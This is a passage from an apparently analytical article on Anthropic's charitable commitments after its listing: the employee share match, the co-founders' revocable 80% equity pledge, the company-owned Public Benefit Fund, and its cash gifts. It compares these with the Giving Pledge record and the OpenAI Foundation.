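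The match now looks very expensive, at $53 billion for about 2,650 participants, or an average of $20 million each. Nobody at Anthropic could have expected that when the company was hiring its early staff, so it is fairer to judge the promise by what it seemed likely to cost then. Offering three shares for one was cheap when the shares were worth little, and it may have attracted people who could have earned more cash elsewhere. Anthropic later offered new recruits a smaller match, which suggests that it no longer thought the original terms were worth the cost.

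Anthropic's legal form offers a weaker defense than it first seems, because even an ordinary Delaware company may make reasonable gifts to charity. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a gift of company stock, using the limit on corporate tax deductions for charitable gifts as a guide to what was reasonable. That limit is now 10% of taxable income. Taxable income differs from operating profit, but Anthropic's third-quarter charge for the match exceeded its operating profit before the charge, so an ordinary company giving on this scale might have to justify its gifts.

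Anthropic has more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests and the company's stated purpose. Delaware courts generally accept the directors' decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and chose something a sensible person could defend. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over such a decision only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

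However, Anthropic's stated purpose concerns the responsible development of AI, and employees can direct matched shares to an animal shelter or an opera house. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that every such gift advances that purpose. It can more easily defend the match as a form of pay, which any company's board has broad discretion to set. That defense depends on whether the match attracts and keeps people Anthropic would otherwise have lost.

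## The co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity

The co-founders' pledge costs Anthropic's other shareholders nothing, because giving away existing shares causes no dilution and adds no expense to the company's accounts. The pledge covers more than twice as many shares as the match probably will, but nobody can enforce the pledge.

### From a passing remark to the S-1

The co-founders seem to have first mentioned the pledge publicly in December 2024, in passing during a long video. Anthropic was then worth a small fraction of what it is now, so the seven made the pledge before they knew how much money it would involve.

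Dario Amodei drew more attention to the pledge in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. He wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of "our wealth". The passage that Sataua quotes from the October S-1 instead describes each co-founder as having pledged "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes.

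The two statements may also cover different people, because Amodei's "all" could include Benjamin Mann, whom the S-1 does not count as a co-founder. It is unclear whether Mann has made the same promise.

### Amodei's argument about concentrated wealth

Amodei expects AI to make the economy grow very fast, with much of the gain going to a few companies and their owners. He compares this with the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of America's annual output. The same fraction today would be about $600 billion. Elon Musk's fortune was already larger than that when Amodei wrote, before AI had had much effect on the economy.

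He worries more about power than about envy or luxury. Very large fortunes can buy political influence. He also argues that democracy rests partly on the leverage ordinary people have over the rich and over governments because the economy needs their work. If AI does most of the work, they lose that leverage just as a few people become far richer. The danger, in a line that Sataua quotes, is "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

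From this he concludes that people who get rich from AI have an obligation to help. He criticizes others in the technology industry for dismissing philanthropy as useless or fraudulent, and points to the lives saved by the Gates Foundation and by PEPFAR, the American government's program against HIV. But he does not think donations will be enough, and he expects governments to need progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular.

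The co-founders' fortunes are still well below the level that worries him. At the 3 December close of $121.04, the seven together held about $204 billion of stock, about a third of his $600 billion figure. Each would keep nearly $6 billion after giving away 80%.

The pledge addresses his worry about power only if the donors also give up control of the money. A co-founder who gives $20 billion to an independent charity no longer controls it, but one who puts it in a family foundation can direct it for life and pass that control to their children. Critics of billionaire philanthropy see such foundations as another form of concentrated power.

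The pledge is also in some tension with Amodei's support for higher taxes. If the co-founders sold the pledged shares at $121.04, they would owe up to $39 billion in federal tax on the gains, a tax nobody pays if they give the shares to charity. Whether the public is better off depends on what the charities do with the money and what Congress would have done with the tax revenue.

### Wealth or equity

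Nearly all the co-founders' wealth is probably Anthropic stock, so 80% of their wealth is now about the same as 80% of their Anthropic equity. The two amounts could differ greatly once the co-founders start selling shares.

Suppose a co-founder with 240 million shares sells 100 million of them at $100 each and keeps about $7.6 billion after federal tax. The share price then falls to $20, leaving the other 140 million shares worth $2.8 billion. A promise to give 80% of wealth would now mean giving $8.3 billion, compared with $2.2 billion if the promise covered only the Anthropic shares still owned.

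The S-1's wording could also refer to 80% of the shares each founder held on some fixed date. In that case, the co-founder in the example would owe charity 192 million shares, more than he or she still has, and would have to make up the difference in cash. This reading is stricter about early sales, but it doesn't cover money from other sources, such as salary or a later company.

The essay's wording is better for charities if Anthropic does badly after the founders have sold some stock. Investors and journalists will probably hold the founders to the S-1's version, since it is more recent and Anthropic's lawyers reviewed it.

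### What the filing leaves open

Anthropic describes the pledges in the S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, according to Canelakes. Each co-founder can reduce or drop their pledge at any time. No charity could sue to enforce the pledges, because the co-founders have not named one and get nothing in return. The wording also protects Anthropic, since an investor who bought shares because of the pledges would find it hard to claim that the company had misled them.

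The co-founders could fulfill the pledge next year, over several decades or in their wills, although their lockup rules out most gifts before mid-2027. Although the percentage is fixed, the amount is uncertain because it depends on the share price and on which shares count.

The founders have not committed themselves to any recipients or any type of vehicle. Sataua mentions charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds and "other philanthropic vehicles". The choice affects both how fast the money moves and how much the public can see:

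- A private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year and publish its grants.
- A donor-advised fund has no payout deadline, and its sponsor need not reveal which donor recommended a grant.
- A limited liability company, which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose for their giving, can mix grants with investments and political spending, and publishes only what its owners want to publish.

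A founder who moves shares into their own limited liability company has not legally given anything away. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether such a transfer would count towards the pledge.

Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which is about 2.3% of what he would have to give under the pledge if those shares are counted as part of his original holding. The other co-founders may also have given shares, but the ownership table would not show gifts in which the donor kept no vote.

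The co-founders have little tax incentive to give quickly. Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report republished by the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan. On that income, the 30% limit would let him deduct at most $5.4 million a year for gifts of shares, while his pledge is worth about $23 billion. The limit rises in years when he sells stock. If he leaves the shares to charity in his will, his estate avoids the 40% federal estate tax on them.

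### What 80% is worth

The seven co-founders hold 1.686 billion shares, so their 80% pledge covers 1.35 billion. Each $1 increase in the share price adds $1.35 billion to the pledge's value.

| Price per share | Value of the pledge | Average gift per co-founder | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (last private round) | $79 billion | $11.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $73.85 (late November low) | $100 billion | $14.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
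| $83.00 (offer price) | $112 billion | $16.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $121.04 (3 December close) | $163 billion | $23.3 billion | $5.8 billion |

When the S-1 came out, headlines used the lowest figure, based on a company valuation of about $1 trillion. By early December the pledge had doubled in value, although the founders' promise had not changed.

At the 3 December close, the pledge is worth about a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025*, 2026).

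Charities could not turn all of the pledged stock into cash at that price. The pledge covers 1.35 billion shares, while Anthropic's record-breaking public offering was 1.13 billion shares, including the underwriters' extra allotment. If recipients sold that much stock within a few months, they would push the price down.

### Giving away shares and keeping control

Founders of listed companies often put off donating their shares because they would lose the votes that come with them. Anthropic's co-founders have largely removed this obstacle, because their control comes from the Founder LLC's Class F share.

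According to the cover of Anthropic's S-1, that share carries however many votes equal 50.1% of the total voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally. These include electing the minority of directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. The share's voting power stays at 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more shares or the founders give shares away.

A co-founder must keep 2% of their Class A shares to stay in the Founder LLC. For a typical founder, that is a little under 5 million shares, worth about $580 million on 3 December. A founder who gives away exactly 80% keeps ten times the required amount. A founder who wanted to give away everything would have to leave the LLC.

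Lichtenberg reports that the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 days. At least five of the seven would therefore have to leave. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board has no end date, although it can be amended. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge once enough founders have left.

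Zuckerberg wanted something similar. In December 2015 he and Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. A few months later, Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting stock that would have let him do this and still control the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. He said the share price had risen enough that he could fund his philanthropy for many years without losing control. Anthropic adopted its structure before it listed, so public investors knew about it when they bought.

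#### Is it good for a company when its controllers own little of it?

The co-founders held about 9.2% of Anthropic after the listing and the private share sale. If they gave away 80% of that, as pledged, they would own 1.8% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote. At the LLC's minimum, they would own less than 0.2%.

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that it is dangerous for other investors when someone controls a company with only a small stake in it. A controller who owns 2% of a company bears only 2% of the cost of a bad decision but may get all of its private benefits, such as prestige, a job for life or a favorable deal with another business. The controller also has less reason to step aside for a better manager.

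Anthropic defends the founders' control by saying they will protect its mission, and Ya Libnan reports that an early copy of the filing described them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the main danger is that an AI company will compromise safety to make money, the pledge may help, because the people in control gain less from a higher share price. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees it wants to be "financially disinterested".

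Both arguments can be right, because they concern different failures. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry that founders will run the company badly or for themselves, while Anthropic's concern is too much focus on profit. In either case, the pledge won't change the founders' incentives until they carry it out, and they still own $204 billion of stock.

### How often billionaires keep giving pledges

The best available evidence comes from the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give most of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 people, couples and families from 30 countries have joined, and they "give at their own pace", according to The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Like the Anthropic pledge, it is a public promise with no legal force. The organization does not track what its members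 have given.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, tried to do so for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that campaigns for stricter rules on philanthropy. They took each signer's wealth from Forbes and estimated lifetime giving from foundations' tax returns, rankings of large donors and press reports. They then calculated:

share given = lifetime giving ÷ (current wealth + lifetime giving)

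A signer who reached 50% had fulfilled the pledge. For those who had died, they used wealth at death and included bequests.

The results for living donors were poor. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still alive and still billionaires in 2025. These 32 had given away about 18% of their combined wealth. Only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half of their wealth, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. The group's combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation.

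Signers who have died are the fairer test, because a living signer can still leave the money in a will. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, and the average share given was 43%. Collins and colleagues put 13 others below half, some with estates still unsettled, which leaves one unaccounted for.

Several of the signers who have died had moved money to their families before the pledge could apply to it. The banker David Rockefeller was worth $3.3 billion when he died in 2017, but most of this was in trusts for his children, and about $700 million went to charity. Albert Ueltschi, who made his money in pilot training, had put about half of his assets in trusts for his heirs and gave about $400 million in all. Anthropic's co-founders could reduce their pledges in the same way by counting only the shares they own personally.

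#### Problems with the numbers

The 50% threshold is also lower than the 80% that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged. The hotel heir Barron Hilton, one of the eight who met the threshold, gave 77%, just short of that. Only one of the 22, the retail entrepreneur Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire fortune while he was alive.

On the other hand, the method makes living donors look worse than they are. Collins and colleagues calculated the percentage only for signers who were still billionaires, which leaves out seven who had dropped below a billion dollars largely because they had given so much away. Those seven are the most likely to have kept their word.

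The formula also penalizes people who give early, because it counts a gift at its value on the day of the gift but the remaining wealth at today's prices. Suppose an Anthropic co-founder gives away 80% of her shares at $83 and keeps the rest, and the price then rises fourfold to $332. The shares she kept are now worth as much as her gifts were when she made them, so the formula gives her a score of 50%, although she has given away the 80% she pledged.

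By late 2024, Warren Buffett had given away about 57% of the Berkshire Hathaway shares he held in 2006, when he first pledged to give away his stock. Measured in dollars, he had given away only 30% of his fortune, according to a Forbes estimate cited by Fortune (2026). Counting shares makes more sense when the pledge was made in shares.

Some of the review's figures are also inconsistent. Collins and colleagues say that the 22 dead signers were worth $43.4 billion in total when they died, but give $59 billion for 14 of the same people. An error of that size does not change the count of eight, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the averages.

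Press coverage added another mistake. The headline of Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, was that only 9 of the 256 signers had followed through. The nine are the Arnolds and the eight dead donors, but Collins and colleagues calculated results for only 54 signers, so nobody knows how many of the other 202 have given half.

#### Replies from the Giving Pledge

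The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the review relied on incomplete data and left out important types of giving, "such as gifts made to foundations and other intermediaries". The first complaint is fair, since Collins and colleagues admit they could not see anonymous gifts, most gifts to donor-advised funds, or giving through private companies. The second is mostly wrong, because they did count gifts to foundations. Of the $206 billion they estimate the 2010 signers have given, $164 billion went to private foundations.

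If anything, this is generous to the signers, since money in a foundation may take decades to reach a working charity. In 2023, the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation, which received most of Barron Hilton's estate, made $280 million in grants, about 4% of its $7.1 billion in assets. Foundations set up by the living 2010 signers paid out a median of 9.2%.

Taryn Jensen, interim head of the Giving Pledge, has said that many signers have already met their commitments. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reports her statement without supporting names or numbers. Chuck Collins himself does not want the pledge to close. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), that it has helped get very rich people to explain their giving in public and learn from each other.

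Estates can also take years to settle, and in the meantime a signer can appear not to have kept the pledge. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018, and his estate paid a $3.1 billion bequest seven years later, Fortune reports. The bequest was a small part of his fortune of about $20 billion.

#### Changing one's mind

A promise without legal force also depends on what other rich people think of it. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to take their names off the Giving Pledge, and says most of those he has talked to regret signing. Angelo reports that only four people joined in 2024 and 14 in 2025, compared with 57 Americans in the first year. Buffett still called the pledge "quite a success" in March 2026, according to *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026).

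Some pledges fail because the donor loses the money. Sam Bankman-Fried signed the Giving Pledge when he was worth billions on paper, but almost all of it was tied to his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Anthropic's founders also have nearly all their wealth in one company, and they can't diversify much until their lockup ends. Anthropic is, however, a much larger business than FTX was, with audited accounts and publicly traded shares.

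Buffett's case shows how much a sincere donor's plans can change. In his 2010 pledge letter, *My Philanthropic Pledge*, he promised more than 99% of his wealth. At first, most of his gifts went to the Gates Foundation, but in 2024 he announced that gifts to the foundation would stop at his death and that his three children would distribute his remaining wealth. When he died on 1 December 2026, he had given at least $66 billion and still had about $157.5 billion, according to *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026). His remaining shares are due to go to four family foundations by the end of 2034.

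His original letter also called for charities to spend all the money within ten years of his estate being settled. The 2034 deadline applies only to the transfer of the shares, and the foundations may spend the proceeds later. So far he has kept his promise about how much to give, but he has changed the recipients and relaxed the timetable. Anthropic's founders have not specified recipients or a timetable, so they could change their plans for both without breaking any promise.

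A pledge is easier to check when it states an amount and a deadline. Jeff Bezos, who has not signed the Giving Pledge, promised in 2020 to give $10 billion through his Earth Fund by 2030 to fight climate change and protect nature. *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026) reports that the fund has spent about a quarter of that amount with four years left. Outsiders can already see that he is behind schedule, but they have no schedule for checking the Anthropic co-founders' giving.

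The public will be able to see some of the gifts. Directors and senior executives of listed American companies must report gifts of their company's stock within two business days, so Dario and Daniela Amodei will have to disclose theirs while they remain in those roles.

### Promises that bind

A founder's pledge to donate can be legally binding. Founders Pledge, a charity that started in London in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to sign a contract to donate a chosen percentage of what they personally receive when they sell their shares. It has reported more than $10 billion in pledges and over $1 billion in donations. Most members have not yet sold their companies, and many never will at a profit, so the gap between those figures is not evidence of broken promises. Nobody seems to have tested whether its members give more reliably than people whose pledges are not binding.

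A completed gift is more certain than any contract to give. Feeney transferred his stake in the chain Duty Free Shoppers to his foundation in 1984, more than 25 years before he signed the Giving Pledge, so when he signed he no longer had a fortune he might be tempted to keep.

Yvon Chouinard and his family did something similar with the clothing company Patagonia in 2022. They gave 98% of its stock, all non-voting, to an environmental nonprofit and put the 2% with voting rights into a trust they help guide. They gave up the company's profits immediately but kept their influence over how it is run.

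Anthropic's founders already hold their votes separately from their wealth, which is what made this possible at Patagonia. Once the lockup ends, they could transfer all 1.35 billion shares in a single day to charities or donor-advised funds, which would sell them gradually. The founders would still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

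## The company's own giving through the Public Benefit Fund and in cash

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, which it announced on 18 October 2026, and has promised $400 million for three named purposes. The company controls the fund, while employees recommend recipients under the match and the co-founders will choose their own.

The fund is separate from the match (ABC News, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026), though Anthropic announced the fund as part of a combined total of roughly 20% of its shares. The fund receives shares whether or not any employee donates, and employees have no say in its grants. The match uses different shares. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before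 30 September.

### Shares that have not left the company

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) owned solely by Anthropic. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth a little over $100 billion at the 3 December close. By comparison, the Gates Foundation had an endowment of about $77 billion at the end of 2024.

Anthropic has not announced any gift from the fund, and moving the shares into it was not a gift. Creating new shares and keeping them in a subsidiary leaves a company and its shareholders about as rich as before. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an article on an explainer site built with Claude, quotes the relevant passages of the S-1, in which Anthropic states that the shares are legally outstanding but do not count as outstanding in its accounts while the subsidiary holds them.

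Other shareholders start to bear the cost when shares leave the fund. If the fund donated 100 million shares at a price of $100, Anthropic would record an expense of $10 billion and its other shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, just as with the match. The fund could also sell the shares for $10 billion and donate the cash, which would leave other shareholders in much the same position.

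### Why Anthropic chose an LLC

Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose an LLC over a charity to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving". It might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It thinks "bolder approaches may be needed" for that problem.

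An American charity can give money to people who are poor or in distress, but it generally can't pay people who are comfortably off just because they lost a job to AI. An LLC can pay anyone and can also invest in businesses. But even $100 billion would not go far if many people needed help, since paying ten million workers $10,000 each would use all of it.

Using an LLC instead of a charity costs Anthropic little in tax. A donation of shares to a charity would have qualified for a deduction immediately, but Anthropic could probably have deducted only a small part of a gift this large, even with five years to use up the excess, because of its third-quarter operating loss and the 10% limit on corporate charitable deductions.

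The public gives up more because the fund is an LLC rather than a charity. A charity must keep its assets in charitable use permanently, and a state attorney general can take it to court if it does not. If the fund were a private foundation, it would also have to publish its grants and pay out about $5 billion a year at the 3 December price. None of these rules apply to an LLC. Its owner can normally close it and take back the assets, so Anthropic would need to adopt further rules to make the commitment permanent.

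Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The promise on lobbying is stricter than the law, which lets charities do a limited amount. But it is only a company promise, and Token Runner notes that Anthropic did not repeat it in its S-1 registration statement. Investors can sue over misleading statements in that filing, so a promise there would have carried more weight than one on the company's website.

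### Who controls the fund

Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until the board approves a separate governance structure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The co-founders use their Class F share to decide the other three seats.

The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Existing trustees choose new ones, and all serve one-year terms with no limit on reappointment. If the trustees are as financially disinterested as Anthropic intends, people who don't profit from its share price choose most of the directors who control the fund. This gives some protection against a board that would use the fund mainly to please investors.

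The protection is limited because the directors still work for Anthropic. They must balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns, even when deciding on a donation. The directors of an independent charity have no duty to a company's investors, and could fund research that damaged Anthropic's business or a campaign for rules it opposed.

Anthropic said in October that it would publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. It has not said who will run the fund day to day, how they will choose recipients or whether they will disclose grants. Canelakes reported on 23 November that there was no timetable for payouts either.

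#### Did stockholders approve it?

Accounts also differ on how the fund got its shares. On 18 October, Anthropic described the 5% commitment as subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, it said in the S-1 that it had already contributed the shares, and Token Runner found no mention of a vote. But an Associated Press report from the same day, published by ABC News as *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (2026), said that shareholders would still have to approve the fund after the listing.

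Stockholders may have approved the contribution in writing between the two dates, which private companies can arrange quickly. If a vote is still to come, public investors will probably not decide it, because the co-founders could approve the contribution by themselves.

### How the fund can grow

The board may give the fund more shares, up to 2% of the company, each time Anthropic's share price reaches a set threshold. The 2% is calculated by counting options and similar rights as shares. The first threshold is $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price of $83. Each later threshold is 50% above the previous one, so the second is $186.75.

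The table shows the most the fund could hold after each step. It starts from the current total of about 18.4 billion shares and assumes that Anthropic issues no new shares except to the fund.

| Share price | Shares the board may add | Fund's total shares | Fund's part of the company | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | – | 847 million | 4.6% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 368 million | 1.21 billion | 6.5% | $151 billion |
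| $186.75 | 375 million | 1.59 billion | 8.3% | $297 billion |
| $280.13 | 383 million | 1.97 billion | 10.1% | $553 billion |

The fund starts below 5% in this table because Anthropic sold so many new shares when it listed. From the first row to the last, the share price rises a little over threefold and the fund's value rises nearly eightfold.

#### Whether Anthropic has reached the first step

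Anthropic's share price has come within 33 cents of the threshold for the first step but has not reached it. The shares touched $123.18 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The next morning they touched $124.17 before falling back.

As Token Runner explains, the shares must close above $124.50 on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. Their average price over the ten days before Anthropic issues the new shares must also be above $124.50. By 4 December, the shares had traded for only 11 days. Even if they closed above $124.50 every trading day from 7 December, they would not reach 90 such closes until 16 April 2027.

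This test makes it hard for a brief spike in the share price to trigger a step, but it doesn't correct for inflation or a rising market. A share price that grew by 10% a year, close to the long-run average return on American stocks, would pass a new step about every four years without Anthropic doing anything unusual.

In October, Anthropic described the steps as increases in the company's value, but the S-1 refers to the share price. A company can become more valuable just by selling new shares, as Anthropic did in November when it raised about $118 billion. Under the S-1's version, money from new investors doesn't count toward the next step.

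#### A limit rather than a promise

Anthropic compares the rule to the pay of technology executives, who often receive more stock as their company reaches higher valuations. In November 2025, for example, Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give Elon Musk about 12% of the company if it meets a series of targets. Anthropic says it is directing that kind of equity to the public benefit instead.

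The comparison is fair for the size and design of the awards, but an executive who meets the targets has a contractual right to the shares, and the fund does not. Anthropic's board may add up to 2% at each step, or nothing. The rule is mainly useful to investors, who can use it to estimate how much extra dilution to expect from the fund, since charities can't count on receiving any of the shares.

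### How the OpenAI Foundation differs

Faisal reports that Anthropic considers its fund roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. Both hold a large block of stock in an AI company for public purposes, but Anthropic owns its fund, while the OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business under it. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26% in the business. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. The foundation also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It can appoint and remove the company's directors.

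| | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | LLC | Nonprofit corporation |
| Owner | Anthropic | None |
| Initial stake in the company | 5% | About 26% |
| Power over the company's board | None | Appoints and removes directors |
| Duty to use assets for charity | None by law | Permanent |
| Outside supervision | None specific to the fund | State attorneys general |

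Nobody outside Anthropic has power over the Public Benefit Fund comparable to what the attorneys general of Delaware and California have over the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general examined OpenAI's reorganization for about a year and set conditions before allowing it, and they could go to court to stop the foundation from giving its shares back to the company for nothing.

The OpenAI Foundation is less independent in practice than it is formally. When it took its current form, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so the same people had to oversee both a charity and the business that makes up nearly all its wealth. The two state attorneys general required only slightly more separation within a year. OpenAI's critics had wanted the foundation to have a separate board.

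Anthropic's structure has one advantage here, because a trust without a financial stake elects most of the directors who control the fund. But a future Anthropic board could change its mind about the fund far more easily than OpenAI's directors could abandon the foundation's charitable purpose.

Anthropic has also said less about its plans than the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, the foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI risks, though without a deadline. Anthropic has not named an amount or a cause for its fund, beyond giving examples.

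### Commitments with a named purpose

Anthropic's other giving is much smaller but easier to track. The three charitable commitments below total $400 million, about 0.4% of the fund's value on 3 December and a fifth of the match charge for the third quarter.

| Commitment | Amount | Date in 2026 | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and action on AI's effects on work | $200 million | June | No figure reported |
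| Claude Corps fellowships | $150 million | June | No figure reported |
| Bay Area nonprofits, through the San Francisco Foundation | $50 million | November | First $500,000 in grants |
| Public First Action (political) | $40 million | During the year | All of it |

#### The San Francisco Foundation

Shortly before it listed its shares, Anthropic pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it is based. The money goes through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that manages such accounts for many donors, and is meant for grants through 2027. Canelakes reports that a company spokesperson said the money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

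The first $500,000, or 1% of the pledge, went to the SF-Marin Food Bank, the Interfaith Winter Shelter, a toy program run by the city's firefighters, and GLIDE, which provides meals and other help to poor people in the city. These are conventional local charities, and supporting them does nothing to promote Claude, although it may improve Anthropic's standing in its home city.

#### AI's effects on work

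Anthropic announced its $200 million commitment on 10 June. Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* that the company plans to start by researching how AI affects jobs and then support ways of helping displaced workers. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that society can't understand the disruption without studying it and publishing the results.

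Faisal calls this the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment, which appears to be a mistake. Anthropic made the commitment four months before announcing the fund, and in October described it as "already committed".

Researchers who take this money will study the effects of their funder's product. There is good evidence from medicine that such funding can affect results. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

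It is harder to predict how Anthropic's funding would bias research. The company benefits from research that makes its product look harmless, but its chief executive has often warned that AI could destroy many jobs, and findings of large effects would also make Claude look powerful. Independent reviewers and a guaranteed right for researchers to publish any findings would reduce the risk of bias in either direction.

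#### Claude Corps

Claude Corps is a fellowship that places people early in their careers with nonprofits for a year to help the nonprofits use AI. Anthropic is paying for 1,000 fellows, all trained to use Claude. At least 400 host organizations also get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits. CodePath, a nonprofit that helps low-income and first-generation college students enter technology jobs, manages the program.

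The budget works out to $150,000 per fellow. If 400 hosts take part, the cash grants come to $4 million, less than 3% of the total. The rest has to cover the fellows' pay and the costs of recruiting, training and supporting them. If the budget also counts the free credits at their normal selling price, the program costs Anthropic less than $150 million, because the company spends less to run Claude than customers pay.

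Applications closed on 17 July, and some hosts were still waiting for their fellows in late October. The Montgomery County Food Bank in Texas told ABC News that it was looking forward to welcoming two fellows, who would help modernize its inventory system. In October, Anthropic said it would add consultants for nonprofits with smaller, shorter projects. It plans to evaluate the fellowship after the first year before deciding whether to continue or expand it.

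### When a gift also promotes Claude

Claude Corps is the clearest case of a gift that also helps Anthropic's business. A nonprofit that spends a year building its work around Claude may become a paying customer when the free credits run out. The fellows will take their experience with Claude to later employers.

Anthropic acknowledges this overlap in general terms. In October, it said that it keeps discounts for nonprofits and similar work inside the company because they have both public benefit and "for-profit value". It presented the Public Benefit Fund as a way to do other things. Claude Corps is a good example of work with both kinds of value, so by Anthropic's own reasoning the fund should not pay for it.

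Bella DeVaan, who worked on the Institute for Policy Studies' review of the Giving Pledge, told Gamboa that AI companies can't be responsible for defining their own altruistic duties, because "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She doubts that any of them will voluntarily set aside enough to support everyone their products affect, and wants stricter regulation and government research instead. Other critics argue that AI companies use donations to win goodwill while the public worries about jobs and safety.

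Anthropic replies that serving the public is part of its legal purpose. Daniela Amodei says that the company's status as a public benefit corporation helps outsiders understand its intentions and hold it to them. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads its work with nonprofits, told ABC News that the only government affairs employee at Allies Against Slavery, a Texas group that fights human trafficking, had used Claude to analyze more than 750 state policies. The head of the Montgomery County Food Bank said that savings from using Claude let the food bank feed more people.

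These examples are evidence against the charge that the gifts are useless, but they don't address DeVaan's argument that the public should decide what AI companies owe. They also come from organizations that work closely with Anthropic. A fairer test would be to compare nonprofits that got a fellow with similar ones that applied but didn't get one, and to ask the nonprofits whether they would have preferred the money.

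Anthropic probably gains more from Claude Corps through goodwill, and through having 1,000 young workers who know its product well, than through sales to nonprofits. About 25,000 nonprofits use Claude for Nonprofits, the company's discounted version, and most have fewer than ten staff. Even if all 400 hosts later spent $10,000 a year on Claude, Anthropic would earn $4 million a year from a $150 million program.

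### Political spending

Anthropic has also given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and supports candidates from both major American parties. Canelakes treats this as policy spending and does not count it as part of the company's charitable giving. Public First Action is not a 501(c)(3) charity, so donations to it are not tax-deductible, and an employee could not use the match to support it.

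The money helps fund opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter regulation of AI and had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic argues that AI safeguards benefit everyone. Some of its opponents reply that strict rules would also protect large, established companies like Anthropic from smaller competitors.

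The ban on political use of the Public Benefit Fund covers only the equity in the fund, so it does not restrict this spending. According to Zinner, Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the November share sales after costs. It can spend that money on politics within the limits of election law.

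## Which causes employees and co-founders support

Employees and co-founders choose their own charities, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown of their gifts by cause. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the causes where a donation does the most good. This makes global health, AI safety and animal welfare the causes most likely to receive their money. But most of the evidence concerns whom these people know and what they believed years ago, and very few gifts are on record.

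### Why there is no list of recipients

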